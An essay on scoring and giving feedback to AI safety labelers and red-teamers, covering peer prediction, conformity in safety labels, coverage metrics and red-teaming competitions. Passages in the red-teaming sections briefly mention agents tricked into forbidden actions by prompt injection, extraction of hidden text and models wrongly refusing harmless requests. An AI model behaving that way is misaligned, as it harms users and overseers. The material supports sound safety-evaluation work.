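| What the two labelers do | Matches | Expected anyway | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
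| One judges honestly, the other clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both mark everything harmless | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both flag every reply with a swear word | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The payment removes the incentive to click randomly or give the same answer every time. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, labelers who make no effort can only guess, so honest work pays best. But labelers can follow the swear-word rule with almost no effort and earn more than they would by judging honestly. They wouldn't have to agree on it in advance, because each would earn more by following the rule if they expected the others to follow it.

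Honest work pays even less when harmful replies are rare. If only 2% of replies are harmful, the two honest labelers still match 82% of the time, but they would be expected to match about 79.5% of the time by chance. Their average payment falls from 0.32 to about 0.025.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that such shortcuts are a general problem. If a payment rule relies only on people's reports, and the requester doesn't know in advance how honest answers are distributed, the rule can't guarantee that honest answers will earn everyone the most.

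*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, was the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. People played a repeated game in which each player received private information and reported it. According to a later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), players reported less truthfully under peer prediction than when they had no financial reason to be truthful. But reporting honestly took no effort in this game. In real labeling, people without an incentive might skip the work, so the result doesn't show that flat pay would produce better labels. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list three earlier studies in which people did report truthfully under peer prediction.

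They propose instead paying a flat amount for most items and rewarding agreement with a trusted evaluator on a random few. Suppose the effort of working carefully is as unwelcome to a labeler as losing 2 cents per item, and it raises their chance of matching the evaluator from 50% to 90%. With a 50-cent reward for each match on a checked item, the effort becomes worthwhile once the requester checks more than 10% of items.

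Gao and colleagues proved that, for the peer-prediction rules they examined, random checks with flat pay could make honesty worthwhile with fewer trusted answers than checks combined with peer prediction. Labelers paid this way also gain nothing by coordinating with one another, because the reward depends only on the evaluator. Dasgupta and Ghosh had earlier dismissed random checks as too wasteful on a large scale.

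Random checks still fail to encourage careful work if an AI model agrees with the evaluator as often as a careful person does, because labelers can copy the model's answers and earn the same reward with almost no effort. AI models also make collusion easier under peer prediction, because labelers who separately copy the same model will often give the same answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a correction for peer prediction. The requester has an AI model label the items, then groups them by AI label. Within each group, the requester subtracts the labelers' expected agreement from their actual agreement, as before. Two labelers who copy that model exactly will match on every item in a group, but they are also expected to, so they score zero. Only agreement beyond what the AI labels explain can raise a labeler's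 score.

The researchers tested this by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. On preference comparisons, a randomly chosen worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 68% for the Dawid-Skene method. On toxicity labels, the gain was smaller, from 89% with ordinary peer prediction to 91%.

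The correction works much less well if the requester's model differs from the one the labelers copy. Zhang and colleagues also used models much weaker than those of 2026, and newer ones may be harder to distinguish from people. Even in their test, some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or really were cheating. A low score could be a reason to check someone's work more closely, but it would be too weak on its own to justify removing them.

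## Conformity and legitimate disagreement in safety labels

Labelers who copy an AI model give the requester answers that aren't their own. Scoring labelers by how often they agree with the majority can have the same effect, even if nobody cheats.

Suppose ten labelers judge the same pool of replies, 20% of which are jokes about religion. Seven labelers call the jokes harmless and three call them harmful. Each labeler matches the majority on 95% of the other replies.

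| | Match on the jokes (20% of items) | Match on the rest (80%) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Each of the three | 0% | 95% | 76% |

If the requester removes everyone who scores below 80%, all three lose the work, and the recorded share of labelers who call the jokes harmful falls from 30% to zero. If labelers' mistakes on the other items are independent, agreement between an average pair rises from about 83% to 92%, which makes the data look better although nobody has become more careful.

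Careless work can also pass the cutoff. One of the seven could get a quarter of the other items wrong and still score 80%, while one of the three would have to get every other item right to do so.

Even if the three stay, their opinion can disappear. If they work out which answer scores well and start giving it, they will reach 96% too. The requester can't tell from the labels whether they changed their minds or stopped saying what they thought. Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for.

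### Applying a policy or recording views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labeling. In "prescriptive" labeling, the requester writes one view into the guidelines, and labelers apply it whether or not they share it. In "descriptive" labeling, labelers give their own judgment because the requester wants to know how judgments vary.

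They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful:

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

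Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but a short definition did not. The group given the definition disagreed about much the same posts as the group giving personal opinions. A requester who gives labelers a brief definition and then scores them against the majority may therefore be scoring their opinions while intending to test their understanding.

Feedback on correctness suits tasks in which labelers apply a written policy. If the guideline allows quoted slurs and a labeler flags one, that is an error whatever the labeler thinks of the guideline. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in such tasks as a reason to act, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. When the task is to record labelers' own views, low agreement mainly shows that the question is subjective, and it can't measure how well anyone is working. The requester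 can't tell a labeler that their opinion is wrong, but can still tell them that they skipped part of the text or answered a different question.

A lab has good reasons to want policy labels. Suppose only three of the ten labelers judge each joke. Of the 120 possible trios, 22 contain at least two people who consider the jokes harmful, so the majority label will be "harmful" for about 18% of the jokes and "harmless" for the rest, even if the jokes are nearly identical. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that such inconsistencies add noise to training. A model might then refuse one joke and tell another just like it. A written policy prevents this, and people outside the project can read and object to it.

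But a policy can also hide a contested judgment. Once the guideline lists the jokes as harmless, the three labelers' objection appears in the data only as error, and later readers may take the high agreement as a sign that the question was easy. If the lab considers a miss much worse than a wrong flag, three objections out of ten might have been enough reason to list the jokes as harmful. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in writing them. Labelers also have to use their own judgment where the guidelines have gaps.

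A requester who needs both kinds of information could ask labelers, for a sample of items, whether they personally find the reply harmful and what the policy requires. Only the second answer would count toward their score. The three labelers could then apply the policy correctly, and the requester would still know that 30% of the group objected to it.

### How much safety judgments differ

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 people for poor work and compared the majority view of the other 104 with labels from in-house safety experts. The two differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in the other 4% it was the other way round.

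A labeler who always sided with the majority would therefore have scored only 66% against the experts' key, and an expert would have scored no higher against the majority. Disagreement is probably less common in ordinary work, because the researchers chose provocative conversations. But the direction of the gap suggests that the experts applied a stricter standard or noticed violations that other people missed. These experts also define the guidelines for labelers. Rosenthal and colleagues describe similar research by Wang and colleagues, who attributed such differences to expertise rather than error: experts know an institution's policies, while crowdworkers bring a wider range of social and cultural experience. The experts' corrections are useful if the task is to apply the policy, but they would spoil the data if the lab wants to know what users would find unsafe.

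The majority label can also depend on whom the requester hires. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, discuss a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 labelers, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black labelers but only 36% of the White ones. At those rates, a majority of five randomly chosen Black labelers would call it unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% for five randomly chosen White labelers.

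Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gaps between groups are probably smaller in most other conversations. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographic traits only weakly predict the safety labels in DICES, even though raters disagreed a great deal (alpha was 0.24).

A much larger study also found more variation between individuals than between groups. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were. Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions. But differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. Some of the individual variation may come from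 how people use a five-point scale, but moral values also mattered. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm rated comments as somewhat more offensive.

Half of the participants got a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller among them but still significant, which fits the result for the short definition in the hate speech experiment.

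Beliefs can predict labels much better than race does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts as only slightly more offensive than White workers did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). Ratings correlated much more strongly with attitudes. The more a worker endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they considered these posts (r = −0.57). In a second study, with 173 workers and 571 posts, the association was weaker but in the same direction.

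The case for protecting minority opinions is complicated because a labeler who sees nothing wrong with a racist post may be just as sincere and consistent as one who recognizes a threat that others miss. A requester can't tell from the labels alone which opinion deserves weight. A requester recording the public's views needs both opinions, but one writing a policy has to choose between them and explain why.

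*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, found that workers who placed more importance on acting morally agreed less with expert labels. The paper suggests that workers had to suppress their own values to match the expert labels. Another possible explanation is that workers with strong moral concerns had a lower threshold for calling a tweet hateful.

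Group differences still matter for recruitment. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that moral values and labeling behavior predict safety labels better than demographics do, but are costly to measure, so demographics can be a useful substitute. A requester can reasonably use demographics to recruit a varied group, but shouldn't use them to guess why a particular labeler disagreed.

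### Disagreement over preferences

Many disagreements about which reply is better have little to do with morality or mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets where several people compared each pair of AI replies. Not counting mild differences of opinion, labelers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand. The most common cause was differing views on how long or detailed a reply should be, which played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Vague requests played a part in about a fifth of cases, and factual and other errors in the replies in 14% and 24%. Some cases had more than one cause. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another when classifying the causes, so the percentages are approximate.

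Labelers also disagreed about refusals. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. A labeler who learns only that most labelers preferred the first reply can't tell whether the lab has a policy on animal cruelty or they just liked that reply's tone.

The format of the question can also affect where labelers disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge replies to 720 prompts. The students rated each reply separately and, at another time, compared the two replies to each prompt. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other, compared with about a ninth expected by chance. The same person's comparison matched the preference implied by their own ratings only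 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer.

Each item had only two labelers, so part of the mismatch is probably noise. Still, a requester should be slow to conclude from one round of labels that labelers will never agree on an item, or that the person in the minority is biased. Rewording the question may resolve the disagreement.

### Learning from other people and copying them

A labeler who changes an answer after seeing what others think may have learned something or may just be following the crowd. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, ran an experiment in which workers could learn nothing from others' supposed preferences. Mechanical Turk workers chose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. The researchers generated both answers at random and put them in random order.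 Workers in one group were told that the first answer was the most popular, and workers in the other group were not.

Workers chose the first answer 52% of the time without the description and 59% of the time with it. The popularity was fictional, so the extra seven points reflect copying. These workers earned a flat fee whether or not they agreed with others. Labelers whose jobs depend on agreement might copy more often.

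Burghardt and colleagues then simulated a site that ranks answers by popularity. A much better answer eventually ranked first, but when two answers were close in quality, a small early lead could keep the worse one ahead. Contested safety items are often close calls too, so if labelers can see a running vote count, the first few people to answer could have too much influence.

Other people's answers can also contain real information. In Ho and Yin's experiments, pairs of workers improved their answers by talking. The transcription task was the only one where their answers before the conversation were significantly better than those of people working alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the discussion and not from the pressure of having a partner. But these gains didn't carry over to later solo work.

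One of their chat logs shows how hard it is to tell whether someone was persuaded or just gave in. A worker who had thought a dog was a Malamute answered the partner's argument about its ears with "I suppose they do favor husky". The worker may have been convinced, or may only have wanted to avoid an argument. The same doubt applies to the high agreement among OpenAI's researchers on summaries they had discussed.

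Testing labelers on new items that fall under the same rule can show whether they have learned the policy, but not whether they agree with it, so it makes sense to ask for their opinion separately.

People who resist the crowd can be especially informative. *Large-Scale Experiment on the Importance of Social Learning and Unimodality* (2017) analyzed 17,420 predictions by 2,037 students, some made after seeing their peers' predictions. The combined predictions of students who were hard to influence could be more accurate than those of the whole crowd before anyone saw the others' answers. This suggests that removing labelers for disagreeing may throw away good information. It doesn't show that stubborn labelers are usually right, because moral judgments, unlike predictions, can't be checked against an eventual outcome.

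Being close to the requester might also make people more alike. Rosenthal and colleagues reported less diversity from the IBM group that had direct contact with researchers, although that group was much smaller.

### Feedback that leaves room for disagreement

The simplest protection is to have labelers judge each item before they see anyone else's answer, and to keep that first answer even if they later revise it. This adds almost no work, but it protects only against influence on that item. After weeks of hearing that the majority considers religious jokes harmless, the three labelers will know the expected answer before they start, so the requester should not send them majority results for contested categories.

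When labelers do see each other's views, reasons are more useful than vote counts. If the vote is seven to three, the three learn only that they are outnumbered. But if one of them explains that a joke contains a phrase extremists use as a code, the seven can check the claim, even if only one person knew it at first.

Ho and Yin describe a method developed by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers first answer alone and write down their reasoning, then read an argument for a different answer and reconsider. This greatly improved label quality. *Cicero* (2018) extended the idea to a live debate between workers, and accuracy on one task rose by 32.1 points to 98.8%. The workers had first been trained to recognize and write good arguments, and the task had right answers. On a contested question, an articulate labeler could persuade the others without having a better answer.

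Before marking an answer wrong, the requester can also ask the labeler to defend it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labelers record which guideline they relied on for each item. This would quickly reveal a labeler who was judging the user's prompt when the guideline covered only the reply. If the labeler cites the right passage but reads it differently from the requester, the wording probably needs work. A labeler who accepts that the policy allows the jokes but thinks the policy is mistaken should still apply it, and the requester should pass the objection to whoever writes the policy.

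Labelers would take too long to explain every label, so it makes sense to ask them only about disputed items and a few random ones, and to pay them for the time. Otherwise, agreeing with the majority becomes the easiest way to avoid extra work.

Some disagreements will remain after everyone has explained their reasons. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings before they rated AI replies about mental health, but their agreement was still poor. They differed most on how clearly a reply set out the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a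 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

Interviews after the ratings showed exactly where the two psychiatrists differed. If the task is to apply a policy, the lab could settle the matter with one sentence stating whether a reply must include the reminder. Both psychiatrists could then follow the rule, though one would still disagree with it. Averaging their ratings to 3 would give the lab a standard that neither held.

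Deliberation is useful even when it doesn't produce agreement, because it can show whether labelers read the item differently, read the guideline differently or want a different policy. The group can stop once that is clear. Labelers should give their final answers privately, so that nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in front of the group. The requester can then correct the misreadings and record any remaining disagreement.

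It should also score people only on items with a defensible answer. If the requester in the opening example leaves the religious jokes out of the score, all ten labelers get 95%, and a careless labeler who gets a quarter of the remaining items wrong gets 75% instead of 80%. The 80% cutoff then removes the careless labeler and keeps the three who disagreed.

The requester shouldn't choose scored items by agreement alone. That would keep questions on which most people make the same mistake and drop veiled threats that only a few people recognize. It's better to score an item only if someone can use the guideline to justify the answer to a labeler who got it wrong. On unscored items, the requester can still look for signs of carelessness, such as very fast answers.

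The DICES researchers looked more closely at labelers who disagreed often, kept giving the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They inspected these labelers' answers by hand before removing anyone. In the group that judged the 350 conversations, they removed 6 of 29 Black labelers and 5 of 30 White ones, so there is no clear sign that the screening fell more heavily on either group. A requester can easily compare its own removals by group in the same way.

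The effort to preserve disagreement is wasted if the requester later reduces the labels to a majority vote. Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each labeler's answers separately. These models predicted the majority label at least as well as models trained only on majority labels, and they better predicted which items people would disagree about. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that models could also represent groups of labelers who tend to agree, which takes less data about each person.

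Keeping every label isn't enough if the model still has to favor one reply. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models, even when trained on all the individual labels, favored one reply almost as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. A model that predicted a range of scores for each reply distinguished the two cases much better, though it could learn that range only from labelers who had reported what they thought.

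## Feedback to red-teamers

Unlike labelers, who judge items that somebody else has chosen, red-teamers have to find the faults themselves, and nobody can write a gold question about an undiscovered fault. The requester can check whether a reported fault is real, but that measures only the accuracy of the reports, so a red-teamer who reports one obvious fault and then stops looking has perfect accuracy.

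### Measuring what a red-teamer finds

A red-teamer can do badly in at least five ways, and each needs its own measure:

| Problem | Measure | What the requester can know |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a fault | Share of existing faults the person finds | Exact for faults the requester planted, otherwise an estimate |
| Repeating known faults | Share of confirmed reports that describe a fault already on record | Clear, given a rule for when two reports describe the same fault |
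| Covering few topics | Share of assigned topics the person seriously tried | Clear from the logs, but only for topics on the list |
| Misjudging severity | Average gap between the person's severity ratings and reviewers' | Only as reliable as the reviewers |
| Calling harmless output a failure | Share of reports that reviewers reject | Only as reliable as the reviewers |

Coverage should include serious attempts that failed, since they are evidence that the model handles a topic well.

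The requester can estimate the number of undiscovered faults by having two people test the same model independently. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. The first person found a third of the second person's faults, so perhaps the first person found a third of all the faults, which would put the total at about 60. Together the two found 30, so about 30 would remain. But both people will tend to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap, so the true total is probably higher.

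Now suppose red-teamer C reports 40 successes, all of one kind. Red-teamer D reports 12 successes of nine kinds: three of one kind, two of another, and one of each of the other seven. Reviewers confirm all 52 successes.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successes | 40 | 12 |
| Kinds of fault | 1 | 9 |
| Effective number of kinds | 1 | 7.2 |
| Estimated chance that the next success is a new kind | 0% | 58% |

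C has more successes, but D's cover more kinds. The effective number of kinds is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each kind's share of successes. For D, that is 1 / [(3/12)² + (2/12)² + 7 × (1/12)²] = 7.2. It would be 9 if D's successes were spread evenly across the nine kinds. The last row is the share of successes whose kind has appeared only once. This is a standard but rough estimate of the chance that the next success will be a new kind, and it assumes people keep searching in the same way.

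C's one fault could still matter more than D's nine if it is severe, and a developer may want several examples of it for training, though the fortieth will usually add little. The number of kinds also depends on who sorts the reports, because a very fine classification could split C's 40 successes into several.

Red-teaming researchers report attack success far more often than attack diversity. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 gave a success rate, while only 11 measured the diversity of the attacks.

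Success counts also depend on which model someone attacks. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, reported that participants in a competition it ran in 2025 succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most robust model and 6.49% with the least robust. A red-teamer assigned the first model could look far less skilled than an equally good colleague assigned the second.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

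Many red-teaming programs use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 replies, which two models had produced under automated attack. For one model, the measured attack success rate was 1.9% with one evaluator and 7.7% with another.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the replies, but almost all of those were failed attacks. The 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that a researcher had labeled as successes. One evaluator often flagged refusals to help make bombs or weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned them. A red-teamer who saw those flags in real time would wrongly learn that a safe refusal counts as a success. The labels came from a single researcher, so they are an imperfect reference.

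The success rate also depends on the cutoff. Using one evaluator's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. The organizers based that cutoff on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Telling participants which criterion their attack failed would be more useful than telling them only that it failed.

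Some outcomes leave less room for opinion. In the same competition, software could check whether an AI agent had actually taken a forbidden action.

### Anthropic's study and STAR

In Anthropic's 2022 study, red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and reported success about 35% of the time. Reviewers judged a sample of 1,000 attacks only after the researchers had collected the data, so their verdicts could not help red-teamers improve during the project. Agreement among the reviewers on success or failure was only 0.55, even with the red-teamers' own ratings excluded.

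Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that some red-teamers had the expertise to judge their own results. Someone who asks a model for dangerous chemistry instructions may not know whether the answer would work. A chemist's feedback could correct this kind of severity error, but another crowdworker's might not.

The instructions left red-teamers largely free to choose their topics. This allowed creativity, but none of the collected attacks targeted the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff found other kinds of successful attack missing from the data.

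*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a more structured approach at Google DeepMind, in which 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations. Each assignment specified a safety rule to test, how forcefully to test it and what kind of user to imitate, and some also specified a demographic group. Red-teamers could choose the topic within those limits.

Two labelers then rated whether the model had broken the rule and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two steps on a four-point scale, a third labeler read their reasons and gave another rating. Agreement was still only 0.50 (Krippendorff's alpha). Some labelers blamed the red-teamer for tricking the model and did not count the result as a failure, even though the red-teamer's task was to trick the model.

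The arbitrators' instructions promised that the two labelers would not learn the decision. This may have helped arbitrators answer honestly, but it also meant the labelers could not learn from the decision. The paper describes no step in which red-teamers learned how others had rated their conversations. A requester could pass on the reasons for a decision without naming the arbitrator, and use them to clarify the rule for everyone.

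STAR's assignments controlled which topics red-teamers attacked, but did not clearly widen the range of topics. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from several projects into 20 themes. Three themes matching STAR's assignments (gender and race bias, racism, and medicine) made up 56% of STAR's conversations and 9% of Anthropic's. Applying the effective-number formula to the published counts gives 7.4 themes for STAR and 8.3 for Anthropic. Both figures include unsuccessful attacks, and STAR deliberately concentrated on a few rules.

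Assigned topics are therefore most useful when the requester knows which areas need testing. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. Leaving part of each session free would let them look for faults the requester didn't think to list.

### A leaderboard with credit for variety

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted something, and one person supplied about 37% of the submissions.

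Five trained labelers checked each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every labeler who considered the request safe but the picture unsafe, so a submission could earn partial credit when labelers disagreed. A leaderboard showed the scores during the competition.

The organizers multiplied these points by a creativity score, which included bonuses for avoiding near-duplicates (0.5), for varied wording and meaning (up to 0.2), and for using several kinds of attack, harm and target group (up to 0.15). If these bonuses add to a base of 1, the highest possible multiplier is 1.85. With unanimous approval, D's 12 successes would then earn at most 22.2 points, while C's 40 would earn 40 even without a bonus. C could also get the near-duplicate bonus by wording each request differently, since the organizers compared the text of the requests, not the underlying faults.

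The scoring could also steer participants away from harms that labelers don't easily recognize, such as stereotypes, and toward obvious ones, such as nudity. Participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the labelers chose that description for only 3. For sexually explicit pictures, the numbers were 821 and 769. Some participants may have been wrong about bias, but Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype.

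### Competitions and bounties in 2025 and 2026

Competitions often give faster feedback than research projects. In the rules of its 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, Gray Swan promised instant verdicts from AI judges, with appeals to human experts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

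Each person could earn leaderboard credit only once for making a particular model misbehave in a particular way. This simple form of coverage credit stopped people from climbing the leaderboard by repeating one success. The top five people tied at 924, which is exactly 21 models times 44 target behaviors, so they had probably run out of results that could earn credit. The competition ranked them by speed. The top ten had 8,955 credited successes in total, at least 14% of all the successes in the competition.

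But different credits don't always represent different faults. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that some attacks worked on many models and behaviors with very little change. A red-teamer could therefore earn dozens of credits for one discovery.

The prizes encouraged different strategies. One $45,000 pool paid for each success regardless of the model, so the weakest models were the easiest way to earn money. Other bounties went to the first person to produce every target behavior in a round on one model. Another $10,000 was for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused, and each person's examples had to be meaningfully different.

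Other programs made different choices:

- A US pilot in late 2024 enrolled 457 people, who tried to produce as many violations as possible from three models, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). That goal favors C.
- OpenAI's 2025 challenge attracted over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Judges considered severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes a $500,000 prize pool for faults nobody had previously identified. These criteria favor D, unless C's fault is unusually serious.
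- In GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, failed attempts carried no penalty, but the share of submissions that succeeded broke ties. The rules also said that the organizers would not correspond about their decisions, so someone who lost might not learn why.

In Singapore's 2026 competition, more than 80 invited red-teamers had three hours to extract hidden text from AI applications, according to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that ran the event. Only six solved every task. Because the organizers had planted the text, they could easily verify success and measure exactly what each person missed, but only for faults they had created.

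A live scoreboard showed participants their points. Hard tasks were worth at most 500 points and easy ones at most 450, and a task's value fell as more people solved it. This gave people a reason to rush through the easy tasks first and try harder ones later, when the tasks few others had solved were worth the most.

Such competitions have become regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, along with a three-week public bounty. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced another challenge worth $300,000 in its *Latest News*.

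None of these programs appears to have randomly assigned leaderboards or bounties to some participants and not others. The rules show what the programs reward, but not how much they changed people's behavior. Experiments on ranking have produced mixed results, and none of them involved red-teamers.

### Novelty credit and private debriefs

Novelty credit gives C a reason to look elsewhere after the first success. But red-teamers can't easily tell whether a fault is new, because a lab has good reason not to publish a list of faults it hasn't fixed. If only the first report earns money, people may rush their reports, or avoid the most important topics because others are probably testing them.

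Repeats can also be useful. When two people find the same fault independently, the requester learns how easy it is to find and can better estimate how many faults remain. Paying red-teamers for their time, with a smaller bonus for new faults, would keep it worthwhile for them to report independent repeats. If one person keeps submitting the same fault, though, the requester can tell them that it has enough examples.

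A private debrief can explain this without giving other participants a method to copy. The requester can say which reports it confirmed, which faults it already knew about and which topics still need work. It can also ask about the red-teamer's failed attempts, which the success count leaves out. After the competition in Singapore, participants attended a feedback session to describe what had worked, but IMDA did not test whether such sessions improved later performance. The evidence that explanations help people on new items comes from labelers doing tasks such as judging nutrition.

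### Distress and the wording of criticism

Red-teamers see harmful material and also have to imagine how to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on how this affects them. Much of the concern about their mental health comes from studies of content moderators and labelers, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

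The red-teamers in Anthropic's study generally said they enjoyed the work. The study's most detailed survey, however, was of reviewers, with 49 responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. These ratings are reassuring, but the survey was optional, and people who disliked the material may have been less likely to stay or answer.

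Ganguli and colleagues let red-teamers avoid topics they found upsetting and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. Safety professionals also advised paying for time, because quotas and worries about performance can add to the stress of seeing harmful content. Anthropic paid reviewers for their time, but paid most red-teamers for each set of five conversations. Weidinger and colleagues paid red-teamers for their time so that they had no reason to rush.

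*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends making employment more secure, explaining how the work protects people, and helping red-teamers deliberately step out of the attacker's role after each session. It makes sense to give criticism only after that step.

No experiment seems to have tested how to word criticism to red-teamers. Research on feedback in other jobs suggests keeping attention on the task, so a message to C might read: "Reports 14 to 21 describe a fault we have already confirmed, and we now have enough examples. Please test medical advice next, or choose another topic if you would rather avoid that one." This message identifies the reports without repeating the harmful text. Telling C to "be more harmful" would be vague and could sound like a judgment of C's character.

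The coverage score has to leave out topics the red-teamer chose to avoid. If D declines 3 of 12 assigned topics and seriously tries 8 of the other 9, D's coverage should be 89%, not 67%. The requester can give the three declined topics to someone else.

Severity ratings need similar care. Long exposure to harmful content may change people's beliefs, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*. If a red-teamer who used to rate threats as severe starts rating them as minor, the requester should ask how the work is affecting the red-teamer before correcting the ratings.

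## The right to see and dispute a score

A requester who asks a red-teamer about an odd severity rating may find that the reviewer was wrong. Any score can contain such mistakes, and the labeler has the strongest reason to look for them. Appeals are fair to labelers and also make the measurement more accurate.

Suppose again that a labeler is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and the key is wrong on 5%. On 1,000 gold questions, the labeler will differ from the key about 140 times and be right in 45 of those cases, so almost a third of the labeler's recorded errors are errors in the key. For a labeler who is right 98% of the time, the share is 72%. Requesters should therefore take objections more seriously when they come from more accurate labelers.

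A single labeler who gives a good reason can also expose a bad gold question on the first day, long before enough good labelers have missed it to make the requester suspicious.

### How an appeal could work

Suppose again that the guideline allows slurs quoted for teaching, but the key-writer has overlooked this exception and marked one such reply unsafe. A labeler answers "safe" and loses a point. A working appeal could go like this:

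1. The requester shows the labeler the item, the labeler's answer and the version of the guideline that applied that day.
2. It gives the expected answer, "unsafe", and the reason, which is that the reply contains slurs.
3. The labeler replies in a sentence or two, citing the exception for teaching.
4. A second reviewer, who neither wrote the key nor graded the labeler, judges the item without seeing either answer, then reads both reasons.
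5. The second reviewer decides whether the labeler was wrong, the key was wrong, or the guideline supports both answers.
6. If the key was wrong, the requester corrects it and rescores everyone who answered the question. If both answers are defensible, it removes the item from all scores and rewrites the guideline.

When an appeal changes the accepted answer to a question, rescoring everyone matters because most of the people affected won't have appealed. On a 20-question test, one corrected answer raises a score from 75% to 80%, which may be enough to cancel a warning. The requester shouldn't penalize people who gave the answer it previously accepted.

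The second reviewer can be wrong too. Reviewers in Anthropic's red-teaming study often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, so a second opinion on that kind of question may be no better than the first. If two careful reviewers disagree, the item probably shouldn't count toward anyone's score.

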